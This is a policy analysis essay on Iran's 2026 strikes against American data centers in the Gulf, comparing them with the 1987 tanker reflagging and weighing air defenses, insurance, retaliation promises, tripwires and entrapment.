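Iran had attacked the UAE more than any other country but later left it alone, even after heavy fighting resumed in July. Though the UAE still had its American data centers and the unfinished Stargate campus, it had changed its policy toward Iran, restoring flights and trade while keeping its ties to the United States and Israel. Kuwait and Bahrain stayed hostile, and according to ACLED both attacked Iran in early July. Iran then claimed to have hit Amazon again in Bahrain, where the company's cloud region had not worked since the spring.

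The host state's relations with Tehran predict the pattern of the July strikes better than the owner's nationality does. If Iran had mainly wanted to destroy American compute, the UAE would have been a much better target. Iran may also have spared the UAE for reasons that are not public, and six weeks is a short period to judge from, but the contrast with Bahrain is large.

Ease of attack probably mattered too. Like refineries and airports, the American data centers were large, fixed sites within easy range of Iran's drones and missiles. More than 70 percent of the attacks in ACLED's count caused damage or fire at their target.

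The Guards' explanations also changed with events. At different times they said the strikes were meant to investigate what the data centers did for the enemy, punish Amazon for helping the US military, avenge assassinations and answer the strike on Darkhovin. An attacker with a consistent policy toward American property would not need so many reasons. Iran seems instead to have chosen Amazon because it was a well-known American company with facilities in reach whenever Iran wanted to retaliate.

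### Washington's response

President Trump responded to the threat against the 18 companies by saying the Iranians "don't have much left to threaten," according to The Nation Thailand's *IRGC threatens US firms in the Middle East* (2026), which cites Reuters. He did not warn Iran against carrying out the threat. In June 1987, by contrast, the Reagan administration privately warned Iran against using Silkworm missiles on the convoys.

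Three weeks before Trump's remark, Ambassador Waltz left the data centers out of his letter to the Security Council justifying the war. When CSIS discussed the list of 29 sites in March, it urged the government to announce that it would treat attacks on critical American companies' assets as attacks on the United States. This recommendation suggests that no such policy existed at the time.

In July, around the time of the Guards' latest claim about Amazon, Trump vowed to make Iran pay "many times over" for the deaths of three American soldiers in Jordan and Iraq. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said its ten nights of strikes were meant to weaken Iran's ability to attack commercial shipping (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). Neither statement, as reported, concerned data centers. The silence about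 the latest strike means little because it was new and unconfirmed, but Amazon had confirmed the March damage months earlier.

American commanders may have chosen some targets in Iran in retaliation for the strikes on Amazon's data centers. Nobody outside the government would know, because one more strike in a campaign of nightly bombing looks like all the others. An unexplained reprisal does little to deter further attacks. In October 1987, Iran knew that the Navy had destroyed Rashadat in return for the attack on Sea Isle City. In 2026, it had no way to learn whether hitting a data center brought extra retaliation.

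The evidence on defense is also discouraging. ACLED writes that while stocks of interceptors were falling, the United States "reportedly allowed some projectiles to pass" when they did not threaten American forces. If the reports are right, American troops had priority and an American company's building had no special claim to protection. In its March 2 notice, Amazon said it was working closely with "local authorities," meaning those of the host states.

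### A patron already at war

The strikes took place in conditions very different from those of 1987. The Reagan administration professed neutrality in the Iran-Iraq war, and Iran had a strong interest in keeping the United States out. Reflagging threatened Iran with a new and much stronger enemy if it attacked the tankers, but in March 2026 the United States was already fighting Iran.

A threat deters by making the other side worse off if it attacks than if it holds back. In 1987 Iran could expect the Navy to leave it mostly alone if it did not attack the eleven tankers. In 2026, sparing Amazon's data centers would not have stopped the bombing, so the only punishment left for hitting them was more bombing, in a campaign that Iran's leaders regarded as a struggle for survival.

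The contrast is only partial. American neutrality in 1987 was doubtful, since the escorts helped Iraq and Iran knew it. Even countries at war spare some targets for fear of retaliation. In July 2026 Tehran warned that it would attack infrastructure that neighboring states made available to American forces if the United States kept hitting Iranian infrastructure. To protect the data centers, Washington could have made a similar threat against something valuable in Iran that it had so far spared. It would have had to make the threat explicit and then leave that target alone as long as Iran complied.

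The spring ceasefire was closer to the situation in 1987. From April 9 to June 17 the two sides fought much less, and the United States could threaten to resume the war. ACLED records only four attacks on non-military sites in the Gulf monarchies in those ten weeks. But American ownership can't explain why there were so few, because Iran spared almost everyone's refineries and airports too. It concentrated on military targets and shipping.

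Amazon opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its Emirati one in 2022, and Iran attacked neither until 2026. This is weak evidence that Iran was sparing American sites before the war, because it was not openly attacking other businesses in Bahrain or the UAE in those years either. Weinberger's record of American ships that nobody had attacked has the same weakness.

The 2026 strikes therefore disprove only a strong version of the reflagging idea, that Iran would avoid striking a data center simply because an American company runs it. They are much weaker evidence about whether a declared American threat made in peacetime would deter Iran.

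That may be little comfort to the Gulf states. The United States has bases in several of them, and if Iran fires missiles at Abu Dhabi or Manama, the United States is quite likely to be in the war already. Kuwait needed protection during a war between Iran and Iraq, but a Gulf data center may need it most when Iran is already fighting the United States and American threats would add the least deterrence.

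### Did the strikes change investment?

On March 2 Amazon began advising its customers to consider moving to the United States, Europe or Asia, and most left. Their departures are poor evidence about what investors will do, because moving a database takes much less time than building a data center.

Pure Data Centre Group, a data center developer, paused its planned projects in the Middle East, according to Tech Newsday. This is the clearest sign that the strikes damaged investment. ACLED thinks repeated attacks hurt the UAE's image as a safe place to do business, and RUSI considers hurting that image one of Iran's likely aims.

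RUSI notes that the Gulf still has the advantages that first attracted data centers. G42 has kept building Stargate UAE, and Amazon said in September that it remained committed to its customers in Bahrain and the UAE.

Much of this activity began before the war, and developers may finish a half-built campus even if they would not start another. Decisions about new sites would be better evidence of how investors see the risk. The reported plan to spread Stargate's later phases around the UAE suggests that investors and officials take the risk seriously but are still willing to build there.

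Amazon depends little on the Gulf. It plans to invest $220 billion in 2026, mostly in new infrastructure, and it announced a $6 billion campus in Louisiana a few weeks before it gave up on recovering the data lost in the UAE. Nothing suggests that the Louisiana money was originally meant for Bahrain or the UAE, but a company building on that scale can delay a return to the Gulf for years without much harm to its business. Bahrain, meanwhile, has lost the services of its main American cloud provider.

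The Emirati government, meanwhile, was considering underground data centers by September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

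## Escorting ships and defending buildings

A convoy in 1987 took about two days to cover the 500 miles between the Gulf of Oman and Kuwait, so the Navy's 198 escorted voyages amounted to roughly 400 ship-days of protection over fourteen months. A single data center would have needed protection every day of that period, or about 435 days.

A ship can also avoid danger in ways a building cannot. The Navy paused its convoys for about a week after the Bridgeton hit a mine, and tankers in 2026 have crossed the Strait of Hormuz at night with their tracking transponders off. A data center stays at a known address, so Iran can plan an attack months ahead and launch it when the defenses are weakest.

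A data center depends on transformers, cooling equipment and fiber-optic cables that are mostly outdoors or off the site. Backup generators usually hold fuel for a day or two, while a large replacement transformer can take more than a year to arrive. If the cooling stops, chips running at full load have to shut down within minutes. Air defenses around a campus may not cover the power station that supplies it.

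A building does have some advantages over a ship. It cannot sink, its owner can store spare parts next to it, and its defenders can install permanent radars and practice responding to attacks from the likely directions. The owner can also move some of the building's computing work to other sites.

### Work that can move

Inference, the work of answering users' requests, is fairly easy to move. A company can keep copies of a model in several countries and send requests to whichever site is running. Serving a user in Abu Dhabi from Europe adds about a tenth of a second, which hardly matters when an answer takes several seconds to generate. But the other sites need spare chips, and a government customer may not allow its data to leave the country. The company also has to make the copies before a site goes down, which some of Amazon's customers had not done in March.

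Large training runs are much harder to move. Tens of thousands of chips work on the same model and exchange results after every step, so losing one building can stop the whole run. Developers limit the damage by regularly saving checkpoints, which contain the model and the other data needed to resume training.

The checkpoint is easy to send abroad. At about 14 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model's checkpoint would take up 14 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could transmit in about 20 minutes. The developer would then need another cluster of similar size to continue training, and few companies leave one idle. An attack on a training site might therefore destroy only a few hours of finished work but delay the rest by months.

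Because of this difference, a company might accept the risk of building a Gulf site that mainly serves users. If the site fails, the service can continue, provided the company has paid for spare capacity elsewhere. Reserve capacity could not replace a site that holds most of a developer's training chips.

### Interceptors, jamming, concrete and dispersal

Interceptors are the most direct defense, but the evidence on how well they worked in 2026 is mixed. *The Price of Doubt* (Jackson 2026), an essay by a US Marine Corps planner, reports that American warships had a "near-perfect intercept record" against Iranian missiles, drones and boats. Yet more than 70 percent of the attacks on non-military sites in ACLED's count caused damage or fire.

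The share of Iran's drones that got through was probably lower than the second figure, 70 percent. When defenders shoot down a drone over open desert, its target is hard to identify, so a count of attacks on refineries and airports probably misses many successful interceptions. Warships carry some of the best air defenses in the world and use them first to protect themselves. A data center's leakage rate, the share of incoming weapons that get past its defenses, is therefore likely to be higher than a destroyer's and lower than ACLED's figure suggests.

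Cost is also a problem. Jackson says naval interceptors cost millions of dollars each, while drones cost about $20,000, and that the United States used nearly $1 billion worth of these interceptors in the Red Sea. Factories cannot replace interceptors as quickly as the Navy fires them, and the Navy wants to keep enough for a possible war in the Pacific. Guns, cheaper missiles and lasers would help, but most work only at short range, so each site would need its own.

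Jamming can confuse a drone that navigates by satellite, at little cost per attack. It is less effective at protecting a large, fixed target. An attacker can program the target's coordinates before launch and add a backup that tracks the drone's own movements, and a drone slightly off course may still reach a campus of ten square miles. Strong jamming also disrupts civilian aircraft and ships nearby.

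Concrete walls and roofs can protect the chips from small warheads, and cages or earth banks can shield transformers. Putting the servers underground, as the Emirati government was considering by September, would protect them better. But nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, so a one-gigawatt site has to release about a gigawatt of heat through cooling equipment that remains exposed at the surface.

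Dispersing data centers, as is reportedly planned for Stargate UAE's later phases, limits how much one attack can destroy. Iran would have to hit ten 100-megawatt sites to do the same damage as destroying a single one-gigawatt campus. But ten sites would need ten sets of short-range defenses, and connecting them for a single training run would be harder than using one campus. They would also need separate power supplies, or Iran could disable several by hitting the grid.

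### An attack by 40 drones

A simple calculation shows how much a good defense would achieve. All of these numbers are assumptions, apart from the drone's price, which comes from Jackson:

- Iran launches 40 drones at one campus, at $20,000 each.
- The defenders fire two interceptors at every drone, at $2 million each.
- The two interceptors together stop 90 percent of the drones.
- Three-quarters of the drones that get through hit something important.
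- Each drone's fate is independent of the others'.

Four drones get through on average, and three of them hit. Iran spends $800,000 and the defenders spend $160 million, 200 times as much. Even if the interceptors cost only $100,000 each, the defenders would spend ten times as much as Iran.

| Share of drones stopped | Expected hits | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | Over 99% |
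| 90% | 3 | 96% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 78% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 26% |

The defenders would have to stop about 98 percent of the drones to have an even chance of avoiding any hits. If they stopped 99 percent, ten such attacks would still give Iran about a 95 percent chance of at least one hit. A single hit would not necessarily shut down a large campus, but in March Iran crippled two of Amazon's three Emirati zones with direct strikes on only two facilities.

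The assumption of independence overstates the strength of the defense because it ignores that the defenders may run out of ammunition. With 60 interceptors instead of 80, they could engage only 30 drones. The other ten would arrive unopposed, along with the three that the interceptors missed, and expected hits would rise from 3 to almost 10.

The defense is less wasteful than the cost ratio suggests. Without interceptors, 30 drones would hit the campus instead of three. Preventing 27 hits for $160 million is worthwhile if the average hit would cause more than about $6 million in damage, which is very plausible at a site that costs tens of billions. The defenders can afford the interceptors for one night, but would struggle to have enough for the next attack and for the refineries, airports and bases that also need them.

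### The Hormuz escorts of 2026

Ships have also had trouble in 2026, even with American protection. About 130 a day used the Strait of Hormuz before the war, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Strait of Hormuz in Brief* (2026). Argus Media reported that traffic fell 94 percent in the first days of fighting. On March 3 President Trump promised naval escorts "if necessary," but Navy officials had privately told tanker executives that the Navy had no ships available, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump* (2026).

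Two months later, during the spring ceasefire, Trump announced Project Freedom, a plan to guide trapped neutral ships out of the Gulf. Destroyers, aircraft and drones would support the ships, but the plan did not at first include Navy escorts, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Says US to Start Guiding Trapped Ships Through Hormuz* (2026). An analyst quoted by To Vima called it "military overwatch," in contrast to the formal convoys of the Tanker War.

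Project Freedom lasted only a few days. Bloomberg Government's *Shipowners Grapple for Hormuz Fixes After Trump Drops Plan* (2026) reported that Iran attacked ships and expanded the area it claimed to control. Trump said he had dropped the plan because allies in the region asked him to. In May 2026 some of the states that Project Freedom was meant to help apparently feared that it would restart the war, whereas Kuwait in 1987 had wanted American protection enough to exploit the rivalry between Washington and Moscow to get it.

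The US military then tried a quieter approach. Ships turned off their transponders and stayed close to the Omani coast, away from Iran's mines, while American forces watched from a distance. Bloomberg's *U.S. Looks to Unblock Hormuz With Quiet Version of Project Freedom* (2026) reports that in one case helicopters drove off suspected Iranian boats. Central Command denied that it was escorting anyone. Bloomberg's *US Ships Escort Oil Tankers Through Hormuz at Night, Burgum Says* (2026) reports that by June 12 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum was openly describing nights when more than 20 ships came out. Smaller tankers often made the crossing and transferred their oil to larger ones waiting outside.

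The American scheme for guiding ships through Omani waters worked fairly well until the ceasefire collapsed. In the week after July 7, attackers hit five ships in the area it covered: three supertankers, a gas carrier and a container ship. Shipping companies began to decline American guidance, according to MarineLink's *Shipping Companies Turn Down US-Guided Military Transit Through Hormuz* (2026). The Navy had already told them that it might not be able to warn them of threats in real time. A US defense official replied that more than 100 vessels had coordinated with the military in the previous seven days.

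Both accounts may be accurate, since some owners were much more willing to take the risk than others. Central Command later said it had helped 1,300 ships carry 660 million barrels of oil through the strait since May (Hilotin, 2026, *1,300 commercial vessels transited Strait of Hormuz since May 2026*).

Darkness offered less protection once Iran increased its attacks at night. Around the start of September, the United States limited its air cover to two time slots a day, according to Reuters' *US Limits Air Defense Time Slots For Tankers Sailing Through Hormuz* (2026). Jackson and Chatham House's *A naval coalition in the Strait of Hormuz should learn these lessons* (2026) had both recommended scheduled crossings because insurers and navies can plan around them, but so can Iran. The British-run reporting center UKMTO recorded 31 attacks in and around the strait in October, compared with 53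 incidents from March through September, according to ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level since Iran war* (2026). The slots may not have caused the increase, since Iran was also responding to growing oil traffic and the American blockade of its ports.

The Gulf states' oil exports recovered anyway, reaching 18.4 million barrels a day in October, 26 percent less than before the war, but total ship traffic through the strait was still down about 65 percent in November (Schuler 2026, *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles*). The export figure somewhat overstates the escorts' success, because some Saudi and Emirati oil travels by pipeline to ports outside the strait.

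In one week in November, UKMTO counted 308 crossings and five security incidents in the strait itself, at least four of them attacks on tankers. That is about one incident for every 60 crossings, or 1.6 percent, within the U.S. Naval Institute's estimate of 1 to 2 percent for ships in the Gulf during the Tanker War of the 1980s. The comparison is rough, one week is a small sample, and UKMTO could not verify the American part of the traffic count. But the similarity suggests that the odds of an attack are not the only reason so many owners have stayed away. They also have to consider mines in the normal shipping lanes, Iranian seizures and the possibility that the fighting will suddenly get worse. At least 25 seafarers had died by November, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran keeps firing on tankers for transiting Hormuz despite hopes of peace*.

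The average also combines two different routes. Most of the missile and drone strikes since early July have hit ships on the southern route, which the United States protects, while most ships that keep their transponders on take the Iranian route. Jackson writes that Chinese and Russian ships pass under arrangements with Tehran. But even Iran's permission is unreliable, since the tanker Sanmar Herald had a valid clearance when it was attacked in April.

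In early December, the number of ships crossing the Strait of Hormuz with their transponders on was only 6 percent of the prewar level, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). This figure exaggerates the decline in traffic because it leaves out ships sailing with their transponders off, including many under American protection. The same report cites a count of 33 strikes on commercial ships in November, so Iran was still attacking at close to October's rate.

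Tankers under American protection can therefore still carry large amounts of oil through the strait, but that protection no longer keeps Iran from attacking openly. Iranian boats and warships avoided the convoys in 1987, whereas in 2026 Iran has made the protected route its main target. On November 8 it also struck the Omani island of Didamar, which has radar and satellite communications equipment. Iranian state media called the target "enemy navigation aid systems." Ships can at least change their route or timing in response.

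### American-flagged ships in 2026

Five American-flagged merchant ships, with about 100 American mariners aboard, were in the Gulf when the war began. The US government was paying their owners to keep them on the American register and available to the military. All five were still there on May 3, so sailing under the American flag had not gotten them out early.

The US flag worked differently for the products tanker Stena Imperative before and during the war. Lloyd's List's *Tensions flare as Iranian gunboats threaten to board US-flagged tanker* reported that Iranian gunboats threatened to board the ship in the weeks before the fighting, and that a US destroyer came to help. In early March, two projectiles hit the ship in port in Bahrain and started a fire, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Like Sea Isle City in 1987, the ship was in an ally's waters without an escort.

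Two of the five, Alliance Fairfax and CS Anthem, left under Project Freedom on May 4. Alliance Fairfax's operator told gCaptain that American forces accompanied the ship. NBC News, as cited by JBizNews (2026), reported that both ships had American military security teams aboard and that Iran attacked them during the crossing. Both ships got out safely.

The flag seems to have brought these two ships earlier and closer protection than most others received, without deterring Iran from attacking them. Whether the flag made an attack more likely is less clear. One of five ships was damaged, a higher share than for Gulf shipping as a whole in the first two months, but five ships are too few to support a conclusion, and Al-Monitor describes the projectiles that hit Stena Imperative as "unknown."

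The American schemes did not require reflagging. Trump's March offer of insurance and escorts covered ships of all nations, and Project Freedom was for neutral ships. Both followed the April 1988 policy rather than the July 1987 one. Jackson, who admires the Kuwaiti reflagging, recommends a US Treasury guarantee for ships today instead of an American flag.

### War-risk insurance

Shipowners can usually buy war-risk insurance, which covers damage that ordinary policies exclude. Insurers price it for a short period or a single voyage and can cancel it at short notice. On March 1 several insurers told shipowners that their war cover in parts of the Gulf would end, according to Argus Media. Semafor's *Shippers skeptical over Trump’s Hormuz insurance plan* (2026) reported that insurance costs in the region rose twelvefold within days.

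Trump ordered the US International Development Finance Corporation, a government agency that normally supports investment in poorer countries, to insure shipping in the Gulf "at a very reasonable price." London insurers could not find out how the plan would work, and one told Lloyd's List that the market was not taking it into account. Dlouhy and Woodhouse reported that several weeks later there was still no evidence that any ship had used the insurance to cross the strait.

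In June, "with limited exceptions," every crossing still violated the ship's insurance terms, a person familiar with the administration's discussions told Lefebvre and Waldman (2026, *‘VIP pass’*). Officials were discussing a paid naval escort, the "VIP pass" of the title, partly to persuade insurers to return.

Jackson argues that insurers and shipping companies, rather than navies, decide whether the Strait of Hormuz is open. Insurers care less about how many missiles the Navy stops than about the chance that one gets through and the threat's indefinite duration. RUSI's *The Strait of Hormuz Problem* similarly suggests that the strait will reopen when insurers offer affordable cover. It also says that one or two successful Iranian strikes a day may be unavoidable during any naval operation there.

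Interceptions alone do not restore confidence, but the recovery in oil exports suggests that insurers have less power than Jackson thinks. Near-record freight rates persuaded some owners to sail despite the danger and the insurance problems. Jackson also says that Kuwait's tankers were practically uninsurable before the United States reflagged them. That is hard to reconcile with Weinberger's admission that Kuwait was still exporting its oil and Armacost's testimony that insurance rates had settled.

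Insurance is a bigger problem for data centers than for tankers. Ordinary commercial property policies exclude war, and insurers have long been more willing to cover war damage at sea than on land. In 1937, after air raids in the Spanish Civil War showed how much property bombers could destroy at once, London insurers agreed to stop covering war damage on land. Specialist political violence policies now provide some of this cover, but a $38 billion gigawatt campus needs far more than insurers usually offer for one site.

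A ship's insurer also knows that the danger lasts only as long as the voyage. If the premium is too high, a shipowner can send the ship elsewhere, but the owner of a data center has to keep paying, accept the risk or close the site. One attack could damage several insured buildings in the same city, which makes insurers more cautious still. An ordinary policy against lost revenue may not pay if the shutdown results from a strike on a power station rather than on the data center.

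A government could make private insurance available again by covering losses above a set amount. Jackson proposes a government guarantee only for shipping, but Congress could authorize something similar for data centers. It could require owners to protect their transformers, keep copies of data in other countries and store spare equipment as a condition of coverage. The government would need to settle the terms before a war, because the shipping program was of little use to owners who needed cover in March.

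The backstop would also have to specify whose losses it covered. Amazon could insure its own servers and lost revenue. At Stargate UAE, G42 is paying for the buildings and probably owns the chips, so American insurance for the whole site would mostly protect Emirati property. The UAE could insure that property itself, and Washington could insure OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies against the loss of their equipment and business.

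## What a promise to retaliate would require and risk

Emily Harding, who directs the technology and national security program at CSIS, has proposed a much broader promise than the Reagan administration made to Kuwait. Soon after Iran published its list of 29 technology sites in March 2026, she called on Washington to treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States. Her policy would leave the companies unnamed so that the promise could cover many of them without limiting the government's options. She also wants the United States to respond to the first test of the policy with "decisive force."

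A government that commits in advance to decisive force gives up its choice of response and lets Iran choose the occasion. The Revolutionary Guards' list of 18 companies includes Tesla and JP Morgan, so the first attack might hit a car showroom or a bank office. Washington would then have to bomb Iran in response or let the policy fail. Even after a more serious attack, it could be unclear whether the promise applied. The April 1 strike reportedly hit the headquarters of Batelco, a Bahraini company that manages Amazon's systems, and lawyers could argue for a long time about whose asset that was.

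Harding's other suggestions are easier to accept because they wouldn't commit anyone to fight. She wants the government to consider acting as a backup insurer for war damage and to share intelligence with the companies, which complain that what they get now is thin, inconsistent or late.

### A list or a warning

The 1987 promise covered eleven named ships for as long as they flew the American flag, and Iran could find out which ships they were.

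Weinberger's report to Congress also made a far vaguer promise, that American forces would keep protecting US ships, facilities and personnel "wherever they are threatened." The United States retaliated when Iran hit one of the eleven ships, but there is no record that it did so for the attack on the American-run Getty oil fields in April 1988. Weinberger may have meant only government facilities, but neither Iran nor the oil company could have known that from his wording.

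People who object that a list shows an attacker what is unprotected often cite a January 1950 speech by Secretary of State Dean Acheson, but the speech may have mattered much less than its reputation suggests. Acheson described an American defense perimeter in Asia that seemed to exclude South Korea, and North Korea invaded five months later. *The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast 2021) cites internal documents in which Soviet and Chinese officials dismissed the speech as a "smokescreen," and notes that Stalin still worried about American intervention afterward.

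For data centers, a list of protected sites seems the better choice. There are few large sites, their addresses are public, and a promise to protect them is worth little if Iran has to guess what it covers. Washington could name the sites and stay vague about the response, which is roughly what it did in 1987, when Reagan chose the Rashadat platform as a target only after a missile had hit the Sea Isle City.

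A list would also let the United States and each host state settle practical questions in peacetime. The United States would probably need a request from the host state before it could lawfully use force, so the two governments should agree in advance on how the host would make one. They would need radar and debris evidence good enough to show who fired, and they would have to decide whether the promise covered a power station outside the data center's fence. Harding's proposal also leaves open whether the promise would cover cyberattacks, which are much more common than missile strikes.

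### When a threat to retaliate works

In a simple model, an attacker gains B by hitting a data center, and the United States retaliates with probability p, inflicting a loss of C. To deter the attack, the promise to retaliate would have to make p × C at least as large as B.

The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for Iran.

| Situation | Gain (B) | Chance of retaliation (p) | Cost (C) | Expected cost (p × C) | Result |
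|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak promise | 10 | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | Attack |
| Firm promise | 10 | 0.6 | 30 | 18 | No attack |
| Firm promise, but American ownership doubles the gain | 20 | 0.6 | 30 | 18 | Attack |
| Firm promise, but Washington can attribute only half of attacks | 10 | 0.3 | 30 | 9 | Attack |
| Firm promise, but the two countries are already at war | 10 | 0.6 | 15 | 9 | Attack |
| Firm promise, American ownership, and air defenses that halve the gain | 10 | 0.6 | 30 | 18 | No attack |

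American ownership may make retaliation more likely, but it may also make the site more attractive to an attacker who wants to hurt or embarrass the United States. With a firm promise to retaliate, deterrence would hold until the attacker's gain rose from 10 to almost 18, so American ownership would have to make the site nearly twice as valuable a target to cancel out the added deterrence.

Iran clearly liked to publicize attacks on American companies, but its relations with the host state were a better guide to where it struck in July 2026. As a loose comparison, a terrorism study summarized in the Peace Science Digest found that countries giving military support abroad suffered more attacks on their own citizens by terrorist groups from the receiving country. Weapons sales were more strongly associated with these attacks than troop deployments were. Military support may be linked to attacks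 partly because governments send it to countries that already have violent groups.

A promise to retaliate could make attacks harder to attribute if it deterred open missile strikes. The Guards boasted about hitting Amazon, which made that attack easier to attribute. If Iran expected retaliation, it could turn instead to a militia's drones, sabotage at a substation or a cyberattack, much as it used mines in 1987.

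The row about war assumes that the attacker would suffer half of the punishment even if it left the data center alone, so only the other half counts as a consequence of the strike.

Unlike threats, air defenses reduce what an attacker can expect to gain. They also help when the attacker doubts American resolve or when Washington can't prove who fired. The model assumes a government that weighs consequences and controls its forces, but in 1987 some Iranian officers ignored their orders. Interceptors also stop missiles fired by officers like these.

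### Tripwires

A tripwire is a small force whose loss is expected to draw its government into a war. It is the closest analogue to a data center that deterrence scholars have studied at length, because both are too weak to defend the place where they stand. The economist Thomas Schelling made the idea famous in 1966 when he wrote that the American garrison in West Berlin could not stop the Soviet army but could die "in a manner that guarantees that the action cannot stop there."

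Reiter and Poast mostly reject the idea that a small force deters an attack because its soldiers' deaths would bring retaliation. They argue that a government can decide not to avenge its soldiers, and that an attacker who expects retaliation may still attack if it can win before help arrives. They think a force deters better when it is big enough to reduce the attacker's chances of a quick victory.

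Their best evidence comes from Korea. In March 1949 North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there might be 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of 60,000, and Stalin declined. By September the North Koreans estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans were left, and officials in Washington were calling the remaining force a "trip-wire." Stalin approved the invasion the following April, after Kim assured him it would be over within days.

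Reiter and Poast also discuss Belgium in 1914, where Britain had no troops. They use German war plans to argue that a large British force, but not a small one, would have deterred the German invasion. This is a reasonable reading of the plans, but nobody can check it.

The Korean comparison has weaknesses as well. American troop numbers were not the only thing that changed between Stalin's two decisions. Communists also won the civil war in China, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Reiter and Poast don't claim that the withdrawal caused the invasion by itself. Stalin had hoped to avoid American intervention by moving fast, but the United States intervened within days and fought for three years. A promise to retaliate for attacks on data centers could likewise fail to deter, as the tripwire in Korea did, and still draw the United States into a war.

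West Berlin, often cited as a success of deterrence, is weak evidence that deterrence works. Western governments kept as many as 12,000 troops there and the Soviet Union never invaded, but according to Reiter and Poast, the Soviet and East German archives contain no plan to take the city by force.

In other cases, Americans died and the public did not demand a wider war. Reiter and Poast mention the peacekeepers killed in Beirut in 1983 and the soldiers killed in Mogadishu in 1993, after which the United States withdrew. The closest parallel to the tankers is from 1941, when attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 men. Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent.

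### What surveys and statistics add

Musgrave and Ward (2018), in an article for the political science website Good Authority, tested the effect on public opinion directly. They recruited 1,200 people online and showed each five pairs of imaginary wars in which one country attacked another. They randomly varied 15 details of each war, including how many American troops were stationed in the victim's country, so the respondents' choices showed how much each detail affected their support for sending American forces.

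| Detail of the imaginary war | Change in support for intervention, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Thousands or tens of thousands of US troops in the country, compared with none | About +3 |
| An alliance treaty with the victim | About +5 |
| Even odds of success, compared with near-certain success | About −6 |
| Several thousand US casualties expected, compared with several hundred | About −8 |
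| Success unlikely, compared with near-certain success | About −15 |
| More than 10,000 US casualties expected, compared with several hundred | About −17 |

A few thousand troops had about the same effect as tens of thousands, and both mattered much less than the likely cost of the war. But nobody had attacked the American troops in these scenarios, so the experiment did not test the part of the theory that Schelling thought decisive.

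*Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (Musgrave and Ward, 2021) filled that gap with two more experiments. Attacks on American troops increased support for escalation, but only modestly. Respondents seemed to be motivated more by revenge than by concern for the country's reputation.

People's answers to questions about a hypothetical war may not predict how they would react to actual deaths. Leaders can also change public opinion, and they respond to other pressures. Still, these results make it hard to argue that a president would have no choice but to retaliate.

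Other research is more favorable to tripwires. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that nationalism can make it hard for a government to back down even when its tripwire force is small. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani, 2017) used data on American allies since the Second World War and found that deterrence failed less often when a larger share of American military strength was on the ally's territory, and more often when a larger share was nearby but outside it. The measure includes large garrisons as well as small ones, so the finding is compatible with Reiter and Poast's view that the number of troops matters. It also suggests that an aircraft carrier offshore is a poor substitute for forces in the country.

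In *Rethinking Reassurance*, Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg asked what makes allies feel safe. Former senior officials from the Baltic states told them that they valued an American presence, but many also wanted weapons that could counter Russian airpower. Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg conclude that drones and ship-based air defenses can reassure an ally better than a token ground force, because a president might pull vulnerable soldiers out in a crisis but would have less reason to withdraw weapons that put few Americans at risk.

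Officials who want air defenses have an incentive to call them reassuring, and what reassures Estonia may not deter Russia. The finding also fits poorly with Gartzke and Kagotani's warning about forces that are only nearby. But a Gulf government would probably give the same answer as the Baltic officials, and it could cite its damaged refineries as evidence.

### Soldiers and servers

Most of the case for tripwires does not apply to property. If support for escalation comes mainly from a desire for revenge, destroying a data center's processors will not create much support. This fits the 1987 record, in which the United States retaliated after a missile blinded the American captain of the Sea Isle City, but not after a mine damaged the Bridgeton and hurt nobody.

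A data center employs few people for the size of the investment, many of them may not be American, and their employer can send them home when a crisis begins. A company would be right to evacuate its American staff, but doing so would remove whatever tripwire the site had.

Retaliating for a destroyed data center also serves less practical purpose than intervening in a ground war. American troops could push North Korea's army out of South Korea, whereas bombing Iran could only reduce the risk of future attacks, since it would not restore Amazon's servers. A president might reasonably decide to let Amazon rebuild elsewhere, and Iran can anticipate that decision.

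The exception would be a site so important that its loss would set back American AI development as a whole. Brookings worries about training clusters that would be slow and expensive to replace. If one of them held a large share of a leading developer's chips, Washington would have a strategic reason to respond, whatever the public felt, but the site would also be a very attractive target. Building data centers this way to make an American threat more believable would be a serious mistake, because it would put more of the country's most critical computing capacity within range of Iran's missiles.

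Reiter and Poast's argument about military strength applies much better to data centers. They argue that the prospect of a harder fight deterred Stalin in 1949. The equivalent for a data center is a defense that makes an attack likely to fail, whether or not the air-defense batteries are American.

### Entrapment

Entrapment occurs when an ally draws its patron into a conflict the patron would not have chosen. *Dangerous allies* (Banka, 2025), a study of the Baltic states, distinguishes it from entanglement, the broader term for any damaging fight a state joins because of an alliance. Such a fight counts as entrapment only if the ally provoked it through a risky or aggressive policy that the alliance did not call for.

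If Iran attacked Stargate UAE without provocation and the United States retaliated because it had promised to, that would be entanglement. If Iran instead attacked because the UAE had tried to retake the three Gulf islands Iran has held since 1971, the same response would be entrapment. A promise to retaliate for attacks on the data center would apply in both cases unless its terms distinguished between them.

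Something like the second case may have happened in July 2026, when the Guards claimed another strike on Amazon in Bahrain soon after Bahrain had reportedly attacked Iran, though they called it revenge for an American strike. The United States was already at war with Iran, so Bahrain did not draw it into the war. If the United States and Iran had been at peace and Harding's policy had been in force, Bahrain's decision to attack could have led to an American obligation to bomb Iran.

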